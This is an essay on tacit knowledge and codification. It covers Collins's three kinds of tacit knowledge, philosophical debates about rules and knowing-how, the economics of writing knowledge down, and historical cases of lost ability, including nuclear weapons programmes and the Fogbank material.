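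Commoncog gives Toyota's production system as an example. Taiichi Ohno resisted setting out its principles for years because he feared Toyota would lose its advantage, before publishing them in a book in Japan in 1978 and in English in 1988. The book did not lead competitors to adopt the system widely, and those who hired experts away from Toyota couldn't reproduce it either, while new employees at Toyota picked it up quickly. The competitors may have lacked other things, such as the right suppliers or patience.

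Collins also says that this knowledge is located in the group rather than the individual, and that each person feeds on it like a parasite. This is the most disputed part of his scheme. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) argues that a fully social account of people's capacities can explain what the "collective" part is supposed to explain.

Collins says in the book that nobody could make all collective knowledge explicit. In his reply to reviewers, he stresses the qualification "as far as we can foresee". He means that nobody will do this by small steps from what people know now, but a genius may explain tomorrow how individuals absorb the ways of a society. He compares the social to gravity in Newton's time, when its effects were obvious but nobody could see, touch or explain it.

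Lowney, reviewing the book for the Polanyi Society's journal, quotes Collins as calling the division a "hostage to fortune", meaning that events could prove it false. Collins would be wrong about collective knowledge if someone built a machine that kept up with changing customs by itself. Driverless taxis now cope with traffic in several cities, but engineers prepared them for those cities. A harder test would be to ship one to a country with different habits and see whether it adjusts as a visiting driver does, without anyone retraining it. Language models are the other candidates. Collins and Thorne grant that neural networks come much closer to joining human society than earlier kinds of AI did, but deny that they have fully done so.

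### The baker and the bread machine

Most skills involve all three kinds. The best-known case in management writing concerns a home bread machine. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi claimed in 1995 that its developers had captured a master baker's tacit knowledge and put it into the machine and its manual. Collins and Ribeiro tested this claim in *The bread-making machine* (2007) by making bread with and without a machine and comparing what people had to do each time.

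Part of the baker's knowledge was relational. Nobody had described the baker's way of kneading until the developers drew it out. Part was presumably somatic, since a beginner can't learn to knead like the baker just by reading about it, though a motor can knead without that bodily skill. The rest was collective. A baker has to judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable, which depends on who will eat it and when. A lopsided loaf may be fine for a family breakfast but unsellable in a hotel. Collins says machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not this judgement.

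The machine sells even though it does not make the judgement, because its owners do. They decide what sort of bread suits the occasion, notice when a loaf has failed, and put up with the hole that the paddle leaves in the bottom. Collins and Ribeiro call such a device a social prosthesis, something that can stand in for a person because the people around it supply what it lacks. They found that the machine mimicked only the mechanical side of a few bread-making actions, and concluded that its success had nothing to do with making tacit knowledge explicit.

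That last conclusion seems too strong by the standard of Collins's own later book, where building a machine that does a task counts as one way of making knowledge explicit. By that standard, the developers did make some of the baker's knowledge of kneading explicit. Nonaka and Takeuchi's mistake was to treat that part as everything the baker knew.

### Can the kinds be pulled apart?

Lowney read the scheme as a way of sorting skills, and put a master craftsman's skill under relational knowledge. He objected that this made craft look like copy typing, which aims only to reproduce something, whereas a master can cope with new situations. He gave the example of martial arts, in which a trained body may respond correctly and inventively to an unfamiliar strike. He also asked whether a jazz musician's choice of the right next chord comes from the body or the culture.

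Collins replied that he had never meant to assign a whole craft to one kind. The three usually occur together, and the craftsman and the fighter both have some collective knowledge. For example, a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move, because the group decides which moves are right.

This clears up the misreading but doesn't quite answer the question about jazz. The baseball bat example shows that a group sets the limits of a fight, whereas Lowney was asking about invention within those limits. Collins could say that a fighter's response to a new strike is somatic, and that what makes it a *good* response is collective. The bread machine example suggests a way to separate the kinds without relying on intuition, which is to mechanize what can be mechanized and then see what people still have to do. It is not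 obvious how to do this for an improvised solo without changing what the audience came to hear.

Stephen Henry, a primary care doctor who reviewed the book in the same issue, applied the scheme to his own data. He and his colleagues had filmed routine doctor's visits, then shown the recordings to the doctors and patients and asked them what they had been thinking. Most of their comments concerned relational knowledge, things they had failed to notice at the time. One patient said that her doctor was much kinder than the last one. Henry counted this as collective knowledge because it depends on what counts as kindness in a doctor. She had no trouble saying it, but he doubts that anyone could turn such judgements into a general formula for satisfied patients.

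Some of these classifications are debatable. Patients rarely mentioned the doctor's tone of voice, and Henry suggested that this might be somatic, because people can't easily attend to tone while talking and remembering their symptoms. But someone could point out the tone afterwards, which would make it relational. Henry also thought in 2011 that a machine probably couldn't reliably recognize a rash that kept changing its shape and place, and that a person with collective knowledge would have to help. Software now classifies rashes from ordinary photographs, so much of that task has turned out to be mechanical. Whether a rash is worth taking to a doctor still varies between cultures, as Henry says.

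## Is there knowledge that cannot be put into words or rules at all?

Besides his three kinds of tacit knowledge, Collins relies on an older and more general argument that every written rule depends on something unwritten. This argument proves less than many people think it does, because it doesn't show that nobody could ever put certain knowledge into words.

### The regress of rules

A teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 on the board and tells a pupil to go on in the same way. Almost everybody would write 10, 12, 14, 16. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton discusses Collins's use of this example, adapted from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The pupil could also follow the instruction by writing 2, 4, 6, 8 again, or by finishing the football chant with "who do we appreciate?" If the teacher adds the rule "add a 2 each time", the pupil could follow it by putting another 2 on the end,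 writing 82, 822, 8222. The teacher can explain that adding means taking a sum, but the pupil could misapply that explanation too. In Wittgenstein's own version, the pupil counts in twos correctly as far as 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is still doing the same thing.

Every explanation gives the pupil more words to interpret, so if each rule needed another to explain how to apply it, the regress Ryle described would never end. But people apply rules all the time, so at some point they must act out of training, habit or custom, without consulting anything further.

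Ryle used a story from Lewis Carroll to argue that even logic requires an ability that extra premises can't supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* retells it. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher gives him another premise: if those premises are true, then the conclusion is true. He accepts that too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More premises won't help him, because he lacks the ability to draw a conclusion from premises.

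Collins made the same point about school algebra in his 1974 article on the laser builders. Anyone who can solve an equation knows that "x" means the same in chalk as in print, whatever the day or the temperature, though a capital X or an italic *x* sometimes means something else. The x in x = 5y is the same as the x in 5y = x but different from the x in x = 5z, unless y equals z. Yet in another sense all three equations use "x" in the same way. As a list of rules for using "x" grows, it comes to resemble a list of every past use, which is no guide to the next one. A man can sensibly say that Mr Jones taught him to solve equations in the third week of January 1947, but not that Mr Jones taught him to use symbols that week.

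Collins concluded that all knowledge, however pure, consists partly of tacit rules that "may be impossible to formulate in principle". The word "may" matters here, because these two claims are easy to confuse:

- For every record, there is some ability that the reader needs and the record does not supply.
- There is some ability that no record could ever supply.

The regress proves the first claim, so every record depends on some understanding that it does not contain. It does not prove the second, just as every whole number having a larger one does not prove that some number is larger than all the others. The teacher can use a single sentence to correct the pupil who writes 82, as long as the pupil understands the rest of that sentence.

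Collins's example also looks weaker than it did in 1974. Programmers have since written exact rules for where a symbol keeps its meaning, and algebra programs that follow those rules make fewer mistakes with "x" than most people do. The regress stops for these programs too, but at the processor's basic operations, which nobody has to interpret while the program runs. People still decide what "x" stands for and whether the answer is useful to them.

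### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Stanley and Williamson, in *Knowing How* (2001), argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, a view philosophers call intellectualism. They reject the distinction between the two that Ryle defended with his regress argument.

Part of the case for intellectualism comes from grammar. "Mary knows how to make pasta" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", which is true if Mary knows an answer to the question of where she could find one. So the pasta sentence is presumably true if Mary knows an answer to the question of how she could make pasta, and one recipe is enough. In general, a person knows how to do something if there is some way of doing it, *w*, and she knows that *w* is a way for her to do it. The parallel is weaker in other languages. Russian has a separate verb for knowing how, *umetj*, that never takes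 a "how" or a "that" after it. Intellectualists reply that a Russian sentence can have the same truth conditions as an English one without having the same form.

Their answer to Ryle's regress is fairly convincing. The regress works only if people must contemplate a fact before acting on it. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing the door will open it, without formulating that thought or any other. And if using a known fact always took further know-how, using know-how presumably would too, so Ryle's own view would face the same regress.

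The swimming objection is harder to answer. An instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right, so he now knows, of a way to swim, that it is a way for him to swim. He may still drown if someone throws him in the pool. Intellectualists usually reply that he knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it in a practical way. Critics find this obscure or circular, since grasping a fact "in a practical way" sounds like knowing how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more precise by comparing it to a computer program. On her account, a person represents a task practically if she breaks it down into instructions she can already carry out. This is clearer, but it means the beginner cannot grasp the fact practically until he has the abilities the instructions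 call for.

Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replies that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. That is too harsh, since the grammar is a reason, though not a very strong one. But the dispute matters little for what documents can do. Even if intellectualism is true and a swimmer's skill consists of knowing a fact, a beginner can't get that skill from a leaflet, because a leaflet can give him the fact but not the practical grasp of it. Ryle would also predict that the leaflet won't teach him to swim.

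### Can people say it by showing it?

Thornton thinks that Collins draws the wrong lesson from Wittgenstein. Collins sees a gap between what a teacher manages to say and what the pupil has to understand, and he fills it with tacit knowledge. In Thornton's reading, Wittgenstein denied that there was a gap. Where people customarily use signposts, a signpost pointing left simply means "turn left", and a walker who follows it has fully explicit knowledge of the way, even though somebody could misread it. Pupils don't necessarily have a doubt just because one is possible, and a pupil who does have one can ask the teacher, who can answer it.

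Thornton also thinks that any account of tacit knowledge faces a dilemma. If nobody can say anything about what the expert knows, it is hard to see why it counts as knowledge, but if somebody can say what it is, it is hard to see why it counts as tacit. To resolve this, he and the philosopher Neil Gascoigne propose that practical knowledge has content that people can articulate, but only in context, by pointing and showing. A potter can say "press like this" with her hands on the clay, and an apprentice standing next to her will know what she means, but someone who only reads the words will not.

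This works well for the grease on the Glasgow group's silk thread, because an experimenter could hold up a thread and say "about this much". It works less well for the short electrical lead in the lasers, because a builder who didn't know that its length mattered could not point it out. Thornton doubts that such a builder had any knowledge of the lead to pass on, but the laser still needs the short lead to work.

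Gascoigne and Thornton's view also offers little help to distant or future readers. Film and photographs preserve some contexts. A camera could probably record how a potter holds her hands, but not how hard she presses.

### Does a group have to share anything?

The regress stops at custom or training. The American social theorist Stephen Turner has spent much of his career arguing that this does not mean a group's members must all carry the same unspoken thing in their heads. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he asked whether shared practices and traditions are real objects or just figures of speech.

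In *Practice Then and Now*, Turner grants that explicit rules may need something tacit to supplement them, but he argues that this supplement need not be the same in everyone. He is objecting to the argument that people must share a tacit framework because they couldn't communicate without one. To share one, they would have to copy very complicated unspoken frameworks from one another without error, when they make plenty of mistakes in passing on things they can put into words. Training works by feedback. The trainer corrects the performance until it is good enough, and the habits that produce it can differ from person to person. Turner also gives the example of American Indians, who became skilled riders by learning from the horses themselves, while perhaps owing little or nothing to European traditions of horsemanship.

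Collins accepts a similar point about machines. Turner (2014) reports, in his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the tacit, that Collins holds that one thing can do another's job without working the same way inside. Turner's argument in effect applies this to colleagues at neighbouring benches.

Two other theorists of practice, Theodore Schatzki and Joseph Rouse, reply that a practice was never meant to be a hidden cause. For Rouse, a practice is what divides performances into correct and incorrect ones. Schatzki holds that the actions of people in a practice need to fit together, as those of players in an orchestra do, but that the people need not all have the same thing in their heads. These replies defend the concept of a practice, but they leave largely unanswered Turner's causal question about how a newcomer acquires the ability.

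One rough test of this is to give several experienced members of a group the same new cases separately and see how often they agree. If they all share the same tacit knowledge, they should agree about unfamiliar cases nearly as often as about familiar ones. If they only have individual habits shaped by the same feedback, they should agree less as the cases become less familiar. The second possibility, which is Turner's view, seems more plausible because it requires nothing beyond ordinary learning. If he is right, interviewing a firm's best engineer will reveal that engineer's way of doing the job, but there may be no single practice of the firm behind it to write down.

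### Is it just too expensive to write down?

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, think that people far too often call knowledge tacit when it is merely uncodified. Kimble describes their scheme in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. It includes knowledge that nobody could articulate, but the economists set that aside as "not very interesting". They focus on knowledge that people could articulate but don't, which they explain by costs and benefits.

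They also point out that a group's members may know their codebook (an agreed set of terms and rules) so well that they never open it, which makes their knowledge look tacit to an outsider. Cowan (2001), in *Expert Systems*, gives the example of an economics professor who uses the contents of the standard textbooks all the time but rarely looks at one. Some of what the laser builders knew was like this, since the effect of a long lead on inductance is textbook physics. But the fact that this effect would ruin the laser at this particular lead was not in any textbook.

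Codifying knowledge involves more than writing sentences. *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) divides codification into building a model of the activity, creating a language for it, and writing the messages. Someone then has to keep the result up to date. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that a laboratory has its own procedure for aligning an instrument. Writing it up takes W hours. The procedure changes c times a year, and each change takes m hours to check and write in. Each year N new people learn the procedure, and the document saves s hours of staff time for each of them compared with teaching them entirely in person. Over T years, the laboratory saves

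T(Ns − cm) − W

hours. The table takes T to be five years.

| Case | N | s | c | m | W | Hours saved in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many learners, slow change | 10 | 15 | 2 | 20 | 200 | 350 |
| Few learners | 2 | 15 | 2 | 20 | 200 | −250 |
| Fast change | 10 | 15 | 8 | 20 | 200 | −250 |
| Fast change, cheap writing | 10 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| The document doesn't help | 10 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 200 | −400 |

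With many learners and slow change, the document pays for itself in a little under two years. With few learners or fast change, upkeep costs more each year than the document saves, so the total loss keeps growing. If the laboratory stopped updating the document, eight changes a year would make it out of date within about seven weeks. When writing becomes cheaper, the fast-changing procedure becomes well worth writing down, although the procedure and the people who know it are the same as before. Cowan and Foray thought in 1997 that new technology was generally lowering these costs.

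The philosophers' questions concern the last row. The economists' formula works for any value of s but doesn't determine that value. For a leaflet on how to swim, s may be close to zero, and then the leaflet isn't worth printing no matter how many learners there are.

Cowan tested the economic view on expert systems, programs in which engineers tried to capture a specialist's knowledge as rules. Around 1992, a firm that processed gold, silver and platinum built one to plan the route of each order through its machines. More than half of the orders were unique, so a library of old plans would not have helped much. The planners described how they made decisions, and the engineers turned these descriptions into several thousand rules, such as "If thickness decreases by 10% then length will increase by 10%". (If the width and volume stay the same, the length should grow by about 11 per cent, so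 this looks like a rule of thumb.) The system worked, and its plans closely resembled the ones people had made. But the engineers had to arrange the rules in levels to keep the searches short, and the program did not reason as the planners had, so the firm had gained a new method for the same job.

This fits one of the criticisms of the economic view that Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) make in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* They argue that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of its original characteristics, and they deny that codifying is always progress. Kimble gives the example of Xerox, whose early efforts to codify knowledge recorded how the company thought employees should work and ignored what employees had learned in practice, knowledge that later proved vital.

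Writing in 2001, Cowan found that an artisan's planning was much easier to codify than some other kinds of expertise, and that some expertise was basically impossible to codify "given the state of today's technology". Because of that qualification, his claim is as much about tools as about knowledge.

The regress of rules also applies to codebooks. Kimble cites Paul Duguid's objection that a codebook must either explain itself or rely on another codebook. The economists can accept this objection, because Cowan allows that the ability to read a code may be tacit and counts training readers as an investment that somebody has to make first.

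They have more trouble with things that nobody has noticed. The laser builders left out the short lead because they didn't know there was anything to write about it, so they never weighed the cost of adding a sentence. An economist could add the cost of finding out to W, but nobody can estimate that cost in advance. And if "too expensive" covers every discovery that nobody has made yet, no gap in a document could count against the theory.

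### Which of these disagreements are about facts?

An experimenter in Glasgow might reliably put the right amount of grease on a thread without being able to say how much that is. Stanley and Williamson would say she knows a fact, that this is a way to do it. Gascoigne and Thornton would say she can articulate her knowledge by holding up the thread. Turner would say a colleague who gets equally good results may go by the look of the thread while she goes by the feel. Cowan and colleagues would suspect that nobody has measured the film of grease because it wasn't worth anyone's time. They could all be right at once, and they would all expect a stranger to struggle to grease the thread using a book that recommends pork fat but gives no amount.

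Much of the argument therefore depends on how we define explicit knowledge. The definition determines whether her gesture makes her knowledge explicit, and whether the professor's knowledge is still tacit if it is in a textbook he never opens. If only a record can make knowledge explicit, the textbook does so but the gesture doesn't, unless a film of the gesture counts as a record. Balconi, Pozzali and Viale (2007), in *The "codification debate" revisited*, thought that the economists' debate had reached an impasse and needed a more precise definition of tacit knowledge.

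Other questions can be answered by experiment. A physicist could measure the film of grease, publish the thickness, and see whether strangers then succeed. If they did, the economists would be right about the grease. If they still failed despite having the right figure and a way to measure it, the skill would be more like swimming.

Collective tacit knowledge is a better candidate for knowledge that people can't write down, though the economists' formula suggests a less mysterious reason for this than that some of it is impossible to express. A visitor to China could write down much of what drivers there do, but c, the rate of change, is high and never falls to zero, and the people who would have to notice each change are those already living there.

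## Can the ability to build a complex weapon be lost?

A skill that nobody has written down can die with the people who practise it. Archaeologists who chip flint today believe they have recovered a skill that industrial societies lost long ago, though they can't be sure they strike the stone as Stone Age people did. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) uses this example to introduce the claim, which he makes with Graham Spinardi, that people could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. Their chapter first appeared as an article in 1995.

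Defence scholars usually hold that nobody can undo the discovery of nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this for explicit knowledge. Much of the physics has been in libraries since the 1940s, and no treaty could remove it. But suppose that building a weapon also requires tacit knowledge, and that nobody designs or builds one for about two generations. By then almost everyone with that knowledge would be dead. Their successors might have the documents, the drawings and even some old weapons, but they couldn't simply copy them and would have to redo much of the original work. The ability to build the weapon would therefore be hard to recover, though still possible.

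How hard it would be to regain the ability to build a complex weapon depends on how much tacit knowledge the work requires. MacKenzie and Spinardi draw their evidence from the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, the histories of the programmes that followed it, and interviews with weapons designers.

### From forty people to three thousand

When Los Alamos opened in 1943, physicists had the basic idea of an atomic bomb and could estimate its approximate power. Some thought little else remained to be done. The theorist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join because he thought assembling a bomb would be easy once somebody had produced the fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that releases the energy). Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought that about six people could handle the theory. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists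 and assistants, and five secretaries.

Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of the rest came from engineering. For example, the physicists had expected to order some of the hardware from the army or navy, but found they had to design and test it themselves.

This shows that knowing the physics was not enough, but the knowledge the physicists lacked may not have been tacit. Some of it was explicit but came from other fields, such as metallurgy, and some depended on measurements that nobody had made yet. One of the worst shocks was a property of reactor-made plutonium that now takes one sentence to state in a textbook. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that historians of the project were not looking for the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge, so their own reading of the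 record is tentative.

The Los Alamos physicists also had skills that nobody had planned for. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for a CIA journal, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis points out that nearly every technically minded young man in America between the wars had built amateur radios. They could solder, read a circuit diagram and diagnose a faulty vacuum tube before anyone hired them. A team trying to repeat the work from an archive would need a substitute for that background, which the archive probably wouldn't record.

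### The programmes that came later

If documents were enough, later programmes with good documents should have been much quicker than the first. The table gives approximate dates from MacKenzie and Spinardi's account. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in California in 1952.

| Programme | Help from an earlier programme | Start to first successful test |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | None | 1942–1945, 3 years |
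| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed description, but no contact with the builders | 1945–1949, 4 years |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947–1952, 5 years |
| Livermore | Access to Los Alamos's records, but strained relations with its staff | 1952–1955, 2½ years |
| France | Scientists who had worked on materials but not on weapon design | 1955–1960, 5 years |
| China | Soviet training in nuclear engineering, but little help with weapons | About 1955–1964, 9 years |

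The Soviet spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the design at Los Alamos. The Soviet team decided to copy the American bomb because that seemed safer than using their own design. Officials questioned the number when the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that. He said later that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. They might have repeated many of them anyway, since relying on stolen papers without checking them would have been rash.

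The British had the best personal contact. More than twenty of their scientists, including Fuchs, had been at Los Alamos. They had to leave the written records behind, but they put together a manual from memory and hoped it would spare them most of the original work. But none of them had taken part in everything, and knowing what the finished weapon should be like wasn't enough to make it. Planners in 1944 had expected the whole atomic research establishment to need a staff of fewer than 400. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people besides its industrial workers, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British also changed the design as they went, so they never produced a copy.

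China had less help. Its designers remembered the visiting Soviet weapons experts as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Pakistan reportedly received a complete, proven design from China but still took several years to master it. An American official remarked that having the recipe doesn't mean you can bake the cake on the first try.

Livermore had the most embarrassing failures. Its first two tests, in 1953, fizzled, and the first left the device's tower still standing. The staff tried to pull it down with a jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos got there first. A third test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Dennis considers this an excellent example of the difficulty, because the two laboratories were in the same country and had access to the same secrets. The example is weaker than it looks, because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and even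 experienced people often fail when they try something new.

The first tests in other countries all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that, at first sight, this counts against their argument. They also note that most of these programmes had to produce their own fissile material, which usually took far more money and labour than the design, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Countries also differed in spending and urgency. After the United States, four countries went on from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them did so faster than the Americans had.

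Iraq is a better test of whether a country can use money to make up for missing tacit knowledge. Its programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money. Its staff searched the open literature thoroughly and bought specialized equipment and software abroad, but they had no weapon by 1991. One assessment blamed a lack of skilled people, but Iraq also lacked a usable main reactor after an Israeli air raid in 1981.

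Together, these histories make it hard to believe that anyone can build a nuclear weapon just by following documents, but they don't show how much of the delay was due to missing tacit knowledge.

### Fifty designers

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, and kept to unclassified matters. By then the designers were using computer programs of up to a million lines, based on well-established physics. They said even the best programs were approximations, and that a prediction was pretty good if the energy released was within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. The designers used judgment to decide when to trust the programs, and they said part of this judgment was not written down.

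One designer tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. "It's too dynamic," he said. His remark leaves it unclear whether the work changed too fast for him to write up or he couldn't put some of the knowledge into words at all.

New designers learned by working alongside senior ones, who also reviewed their proposals. Interviewees said that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Dennis also says that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. By all these estimates, fewer than a hundred people in the country fully understood the work. Dennis says that the United States had only 50 people at this level even at the height of the Cold War, but one interviewee recalled a peak of eighty good designers around 1976, falling to about fifty in the late 1980s. Another put the late-1980s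 figure at about seventy.

A group this small could disappear quite soon. Suppose that a designer trains for ten years and then works for another thirty (the thirty is an invented figure). To keep fifty of them, the laboratories need to finish training

50/30 ≈ 1.7

people a year, with about 17 in training at any time. If they stopped recruiting today, the last trainee would retire in forty years, well before two generations had passed. In practice the skill might fade sooner, because the trainees would have fewer experienced people to learn from and perhaps no tests to learn on.

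Some designers had an obvious reason to stress the role of judgment. They opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the need for tests would have been harder to defend if explicit knowledge were enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, denied the role of judgment. This answers the charge of special pleading fairly well. Another problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons that leave very little room for error. A cruder weapon would allow more error, and a country starting again after two generations might be content with one.

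### Three physicists and a library

The Livermore laboratory had tested something close to this in the 1960s, when it asked young physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources (National Security Archive, 2025). Officials called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that an unknown number of other countries might get the bomb.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had to avoid classified information, and they could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took three years part-time, or about three person-years. After they finished, a weapons designer told them that their device would have produced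 an explosion of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

This seriously challenges the view that only an apprentice of earlier designers can design a nuclear weapon. The three had no such apprenticeship, and they spent far less than ten years on the work. They also thought they had an advantage over wartime Los Alamos because they knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published research on related subjects.

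But the physicists never built the device, though their design reportedly had enough detail for a machine shop to work from. They assumed that their imaginary country had a reactor, processing plants, workshops and several hundred staff to run them. The experiment therefore left out the kind of practical problem that Soviet and British engineers had spent years on. It shows that good physicists could produce a plausible design from public sources, but not how much trouble they would have had turning that design into a weapon.

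The team also had some expert help. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. A small country would have had to learn how to run the test and tell whether it had gone wrong. Experienced designers also decided at the end that the design was good, presumably using the kind of judgment that the team was supposed to manage without.

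James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the report on the experiment, told audiences that the laboratory had selected the three physicists strictly and that they were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Many other people might still have been able to do it, but with only one team, nobody knows how many would have succeeded.

Nautilus concludes that the obstacle for a new nuclear power is access to fissile material, not scientific know-how. This is probably right about designing a simple weapon, but the experiment does not support as strong a conclusion about making one. Frank himself did not think stolen blueprints would be enough. The National Security Archive reports that he said most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer.

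MacKenzie and Spinardi had already qualified their claim in ways that fit this result. Anyone starting again would know that the task was possible, and could learn some of the necessary skills in civilian nuclear power or ordinary military engineering. There might also be a simpler route to a crude weapon than any that governments have taken. The former Los Alamos designer Theodore Taylor once argued that a small group with fissile material could build one using ordinary equipment, although he later co-authored a more cautious analysis. Dennis seems about right in calling a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and not a show stopper.

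### What would there be to lose?

In 2007, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, criticized the uninvention argument. He argued that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties, and that coordinating them requires a further kind of knowledge, which he called "transactional". He also argued that practice changes over time instead of simply vanishing.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's own material contains a good example of the coordination. In the late 1980s, factories sent Livermore between 150 and 200 requests a month for each type of weapon, asking whether a part with a nick or a scratch could still be used. The factory staff could see the scratch but didn't know whether it mattered. The designer knew what the part was for but had to rely on somebody else's description of the damage, so each had to know what to tell the other. Theories of distributed cognition, the view that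 people and tools can think and remember together, set out to explain this sort of case.

Sims's first two points support different answers to whether the ability could be lost. If the knowledge is spread widely, much of it will survive outside the weapons laboratories, since metallurgists and machinists have other employers. But knowledge of how to coordinate the specialties exists only while the specialists work together. A government that closed its laboratories and factories could lose that knowledge within a few years, even if every specialist were still alive and working elsewhere.

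Dennis's third point is easiest to see in an example from outside weapons work, the early days of PCR, a technique for copying DNA. Each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Now laboratories buy a machine. If technicians have since lost that skill, the loss hasn't harmed biology, because the machine does the job and anyone can see that it does.

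American weapons designers stopped nuclear testing in the early 1990s, so they now rely more on computer models to judge whether ageing warheads would still work, and can't check those judgments with a nuclear test. The United States had also voluntarily stopped testing between 1958 and 1961. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust their calculations more during those years, especially young designers whose senior colleagues had left. When testing resumed, a test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons. Models have improved enormously since then, but the episode shows that a group can become more confident while its judgment gets worse, and may need a test to discover this.

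### Fogbank

The best-documented recent case of lost ability concerns Fogbank, a material in some American warheads. It is so secret that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, won't say what it is or does. The agency's predecessor made Fogbank in the 1980s, then decided in the early 1990s to stop production and dismantle the plant. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing an article in a Los Alamos journal, reports that the decision to start making it again came in 2000. By then almost nobody who knew the process was left.

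According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the NNSA considered an easier substitute for Fogbank in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It recognised the risk and planned to practise in a small pilot plant and allow two years for testing in the new factory. But it cut the pilot work short, and the factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for a substitute material, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready while it waited.

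GAO said the NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. The NNSA denied this in answers reprinted in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington. The agency said it had never lost the recipe and had only had the usual difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch, though it admitted that the retirements had made these worse. The Center argued that GAO's findings showed terrible management, not a shortage of expertise.

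There is good evidence that the programme was badly managed. GAO notes that the delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. The agency and its contractor had disagreed about which safety rules applied, and the manager of the warhead programme had no authority over the factory. This looks like a failure of coordination, which is what we would expect if Sims is right. But the staff would still have had to relearn the process, and better management would mainly have given them more time to do so.

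According to the Los Alamos journal article, something in the old process had affected the quality of the material, but the original makers had not recognized its importance. They therefore could not have left the new staff a written instruction to preserve it. Collins calls this unrecognized knowledge, and the short lead in the lasers is another example. So even if the agency had kept the recipe, as it claimed, the recipe might not have been much help.

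By the spring of 2008 the NNSA was making Fogbank successfully and said the new material was at least as good as the old. Its staff had also learned something about the process that their predecessors never knew. If the retired workers had come back in 2007, they could probably have made good Fogbank in their old plant, but they couldn't have explained why the new plant failed.

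## Can people copy or maintain a system they do not understand?

By the time the NNSA wanted to make Fogbank again, the old plant was gone. A manufacturer whose plant is still running can copy all of it, including details whose purpose nobody knows. Engineers can also build a skill into a machine, so that its users don't have to learn the skill. Either approach can keep production going for a long time, but repairing or changing a system usually takes more understanding than running it.

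### Copying everything

The chip maker Intel develops each new manufacturing process at one site and transfers it to factories elsewhere. Its engineers used to treat the transfer as a chance to bring in newer equipment or a better recipe. Gasser (1998) concluded in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* that such uncontrolled innovation could limit output. In one generation of chips, a reliability problem held up a new factory for three months, and the factory took about a year to match the original site's yield (the share of chips that work).

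In the 1990s Intel switched to a method it called Copy Exactly! Engineers now had to copy anything that might affect the process, unless copying was physically impossible or a change offered an overwhelming advantage. They compared the sites at four levels:

- what goes into each machine, such as gas flows and temperatures, and even the width of the pipes and the number of bends in them
- what comes out of each step, such as the thickness of a film
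- how small test structures on the silicon behave
- how the finished chips perform

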